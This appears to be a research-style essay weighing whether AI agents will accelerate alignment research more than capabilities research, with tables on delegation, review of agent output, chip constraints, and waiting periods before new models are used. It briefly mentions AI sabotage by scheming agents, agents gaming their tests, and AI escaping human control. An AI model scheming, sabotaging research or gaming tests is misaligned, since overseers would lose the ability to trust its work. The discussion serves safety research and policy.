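One argument that safety research will gain more comes from a forum debate about whether AI companies would use human-level AI for alignment research or mostly to advance capabilities. A participant argued that systems able to automate AI research would also speed up alignment research, perhaps by more, in response to a possible worry that there would be no time left to solve alignment. Capabilities research needs enormous computing power, which extra labor doesn't supply, while safety research seems to be limited more by a lack of people. Another participant couldn't think of any safety experiment close to the scale of training a frontier model, and some theoretical work needs no chips.

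In the earlier formula, f is the share of research time that people can delegate. This share excludes time spent waiting for a training run, so the argument amounts to a claim that f is higher for safety research.

Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips holds back capabilities research. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that chip production, power grids and bandwidth may now constrain AI progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. METR's investigation of the company also suggests this. Staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks only about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two figures have different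 baselines, and staff may overrate their own productivity, but a shortage of chips could also explain part of the gap. Any shortage clearly hasn't stopped capabilities research from speeding up, and METR thought that much of the increase came from AI's help.

Some safety research needs a lot of computing power too. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, estimated that finding all the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally would take much more computing power than training the model had. Experimental safety research may also need the newest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, safety researchers will need more chips as models grow, and they can't make up for a shortage by doing more theory.

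Labor can also replace some computing power. Researchers with more help can design experiments that need fewer chips, or make training more efficient, as Claude did in Anthropic's test of training code. Capabilities researchers could then run more experiments on the same hardware.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to weigh the labor argument against other differences between the fields. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI could speed up more easily. Averaging the scores within each field gives:

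| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs labor more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
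| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The post therefore predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The main exception is the search for better pretraining methods, which needs so many chips that it scores below three of the five safety areas. The author spent about a week on the estimates, based them partly on ratings from three AI models, and warns that the weights are very uncertain. But the weight on computing power would have to more than double before safety research matched capabilities research.

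Feedback matters more. If feedback were as clear in safety research as it is in capabilities research, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06. Trustworthy agents could make up for only some of the lack of clear feedback, because developers also use such feedback to train agents to do the work better.

A commenter expects long tasks to slow capabilities research in particular. Once agents can work for weeks, testing whether a new agent is better than an old one could also take weeks, unless researchers find a quicker way to compare them. Many areas of alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours.

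### The same agents in two fields

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose researchers can delegate half of capabilities research (f = 0.5), because much of the rest is waiting for experiments, and 80% of safety research (f = 0.8). At first, both fields give agents eight-hour tasks and review all the results. Later, agents can handle 40-hour tasks. The table compares each field's speed with its speed without AI:

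| | Capabilities research | Safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-hour tasks, all reviewed (m = 3.2) | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| 40-hour tasks, one fifth reviewed (m = 16) | 1.88 (up 24%) | 4.0 (up 80%) |
| 40-hour tasks, all reviewed (m = 3.8) | 1.58 (up 4%) | 2.44 (up 10%) |

If both fields can cut review to a fifth, safety research gains more than three times as much as capabilities research in percentage terms. If only capabilities researchers can cut it, they still gain 24%, while safety researchers, who have longer tasks but must review everything, gain 10%. This could easily happen, because a laboratory can build a record of an agent's faults much faster in work that is easy to check.

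Safety researchers would also gain 24% if they could safely leave 23% of their work unreviewed, so they would not have to catch up completely to change this result. With these values of f, the order reverses only when people have to check more than 77% of the safety work.

The example also assumes that both teams can run as many agents as they want. When safety research goes four times as fast as it would without AI, each researcher's agents do 3.2 days' worth of work per working day, compared with 1.8 at the start. If the company provides only enough chips for 1.8, the researchers would have to do more of the work themselves, delegating two thirds of it instead of 80%. Their speed would then rise by only 20%, even though the agents were just as trustworthy.

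If safety experiments grew until researchers could delegate only half of their work, safety research would lose its advantage, and both fields would gain 24% from the same agents.

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Companies do much more capabilities research than safety research, so a smaller percentage increase in capabilities research can add more work. Suppose that, without AI, a company would do ten units of capabilities research and one unit of safety research a month. With AI, cutting review to a fifth in both fields raises capabilities output from 15.2 to 18.8 units and safety output from 2.2 to 4.0. The company adds about twice as much capabilities research as safety research, although safety research grows by a larger percentage. If safety work stays fully reviewed, the company still adds 3.6 units of capabilities research but only 0.2 of safety research.

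Whether percentage or absolute gains matter depends on why people want safety research to keep up. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of further capabilities research, which would take 12 months at the original speed but takes 9.7 months if more trust lets capabilities researchers reduce review. The company would have done 26.7 units of safety research in 12 months. In 9.7 months, it does 38.9 units (46% more) if safety researchers can also reduce review, but only 23.7 (11% less) if they can't. The change in safety research completed before AI becomes dangerous depends on each field's percentage gain in speed, so safety can do better even though capabilities research gains more in absolute terms.

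Work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time has less time in both cases. Legislators would have 9.7 months instead of 12, as would engineers who want to build ways to verify that other countries have paused AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, but they also note that faster progress could galvanize policymakers.

The calculation may overstate how much time people lose. In a 2023 forum debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one participant guessed that work which makes today's AI look a year more advanced might bring later milestones only half a year closer. Investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time, and better AI only partly speeds them up. People would lose a year with weak systems but gain half a year with stronger ones, and they would break even if a year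 of safety work on the stronger systems is worth twice as much. The participant still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance, but estimated that the harm from safety research that also advances capabilities is only around 1% to 10% of its benefit.

The same reasoning applies to trust, because making agents more trustworthy also makes them more useful. If the guess is right, a company that speeds up research by making its agents more honest does bring danger closer, but by less than you would expect from the speedup.

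Opponents replied that finding new uses for existing models is itself capabilities progress, and that small steps taken early can bring dangerous AI much closer. They also argued that money and prestige make people too ready to believe that advancing capabilities helps safety. Their claim about early steps is weaker than it sounds, because if progress is exponential, a gain equal to one year's progress brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year.

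The half-year guess is also less convincing now that AI does much more of the research. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, each improvement in AI led to another 0.4 times as large, so an initial 1% improvement adds up to about 1.7%. If less checking raises that factor to 0.8, the total is 5%. Amodei says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. If so, a small gain in trust could shorten the time to dangerous AI by more than it would have in 2023.

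People also disagree about whether developers should deliberately improve skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. Supporters hope to automate safety research before AI reaches more dangerous abilities. One critic replied that capabilities research also needs agents that reason well about messy questions without clear answers, so improving these skills would probably speed up both. The critic expected lack of trustworthiness to be a bigger obstacle than lack of ability to handing over important alignment research, and thought work on alignment was at least as promising. But that work can also speed up capabilities research, since an agent that games its tests less is easier to use there too.

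### Who gets the agents and the chips

The post that started the debate about human-level AI predicted that companies would assign only a small minority of their AI researchers to alignment, as they already do with their many human researchers. The leading company will probably be only a few months ahead of the next, so it can always say that it must keep advancing capabilities to stay in front.

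One reply was that companies may not need to give safety a larger share of their resources. If a company keeps spending 5% on alignment, its alignment researchers will gain AI labor as the problem gets harder. This could be enough if alignment is not much harder than capabilities research, or if somebody finds a solution that keeps working as models improve. The post's author agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be.

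Another participant suggested that companies might fund alignment only as far as misalignment visibly holds back capabilities. If a lack of trust slows research, companies would have a strong reason to improve alignment up to a point. Once a company could safely stop checking its everyday capabilities work, further alignment work would save it little time there, even if agents were still far too unreliable for safety tasks on which a missed fault does more damage.

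Customers also provide some incentive for safety work. A business that lets an agent read its email wants the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in messages, and it may pay more for an agent that does. Work on this problem can count as safety research, product development or both, so a promise to spend a fixed share of resources on safety is hard to check. A company could meet it partly by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

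Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company can move resources towards safety while under competitive pressure. The delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). These fixes are mostly evidence of better security, which makes models safer to run but doesn't show that they are better aligned.

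Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reports, so investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay. But a single day's price can reflect many other things, and Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

### Head starts and agreed limits

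A company could also let safety researchers use a new model first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests applying each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and committing a fixed share of computing power to automated safety research. The two proposals work best together, because safety researchers can do little with a month's head start if they lack the computing power to run the model.

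In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal limits on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. These limits would include a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could extend.

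The effect of making capabilities researchers wait for a new model depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 60 days and each one makes capabilities research 24% faster. With a 14-day wait, capabilities researchers would use the older model 23% of the time, and their average speed would be about 4% lower. A 30-day wait would lower it by about 10%, and a 60-day wait by 19%, because they would then always be one model behind. Safety researchers could use the new model throughout, but this would give them a real advantage only if the company could tell the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult when the same training method makes a model both more honest and more useful.

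The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, the waits would add only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop trying to build such systems, whatever its competitors do. His calculation leaves out any benefit from safety work done during the waits, but two weeks is very little time for such work, particularly if people have to check all of it.

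Anthropic cites competition as its reason for not going much further alone. *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026) reports the company's view that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads, and that a poorly coordinated slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar point in an open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

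In his September essay, Amodei had proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

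He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants more time for interpretability, testing and better day-to-day operations. In November he called for rules to block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

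An agreed limit on the rate of capabilities progress would change who benefits from trustworthy agents. If every company was already at the limit, better agents could not speed up capabilities further. Companies could use the labor they saved for safety research or products, or reach the permitted rate with fewer staff. Trust would then help safety catch up, provided companies spent some of the saving on it rather than taking it all as profit. Without a limit, the same agents would also speed up work on the next generation of models.

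### Measuring the division

Outsiders can't yet tell how the gain is divided. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress covers only capabilities, so it can't show whether safety research sped up more or less than capabilities research.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research. They recommend that companies compare progress in automating safety and capabilities research, starting with tests of agents and surveys of staff. Several of the measures could help to show how the gain is divided:

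| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' results on AI research tasks | Whether agents improve faster at capabilities tasks or safety tasks | Most current tests cover software engineering |
| Trials comparing people, agents and teams of both | How much agents improve each kind of work | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on their expertise |
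| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams report smaller gains than pretraining teams | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Number of researchers | How a company divides its human labor | Headcount alone says little about what people work on |
| Use of computing power | How a company divides its chips | Somebody has to classify each use |

The last two would need a breakdown by field, because Chan and colleagues propose them mainly as general signs of automation. A company that already budgets separately for its safety teams could publish that breakdown fairly easily.

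Another of their measures, the share of research spending that goes to computing power, could help test the labor argument. If capabilities teams spent 90% of their budget on chips and safety teams spent 40%, extra labor would probably help safety more. Similar shares would weaken the argument. But safety teams may spend little on chips because their company gives them few, so a low share wouldn't prove they need few.

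An experiment would avoid this problem. A company could give some randomly chosen teams in each field more agents and others more chips, then compare how much their output improved. If the argument is right, capabilities teams should gain more from chips and safety teams more from agents. Somebody would still have to judge the safety teams' output, preferably without knowing what each team had received.

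To see the effect of trust, a company would also need to know how much checking researchers do in each field. Chan and colleagues propose using software to record how researchers spend their time, and reviewing past work to count defects at each level of human oversight. With both, a company could estimate the review share and the fault rate separately for safety and capabilities. If capabilities teams reviewed less and their defects stayed rare, while safety teams still reviewed everything, the gain would be going mainly to capabilities. If safety teams also cut their reviews, the company would need to plant errors in some of their work to find out whether a low defect count meant few defects or missed ones.

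Companies may not want to publish some of this, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures such as the use of computing power confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. Industry totals would show whether safety research was falling behind overall, but not whether a particular company was devoting almost no resources to it.
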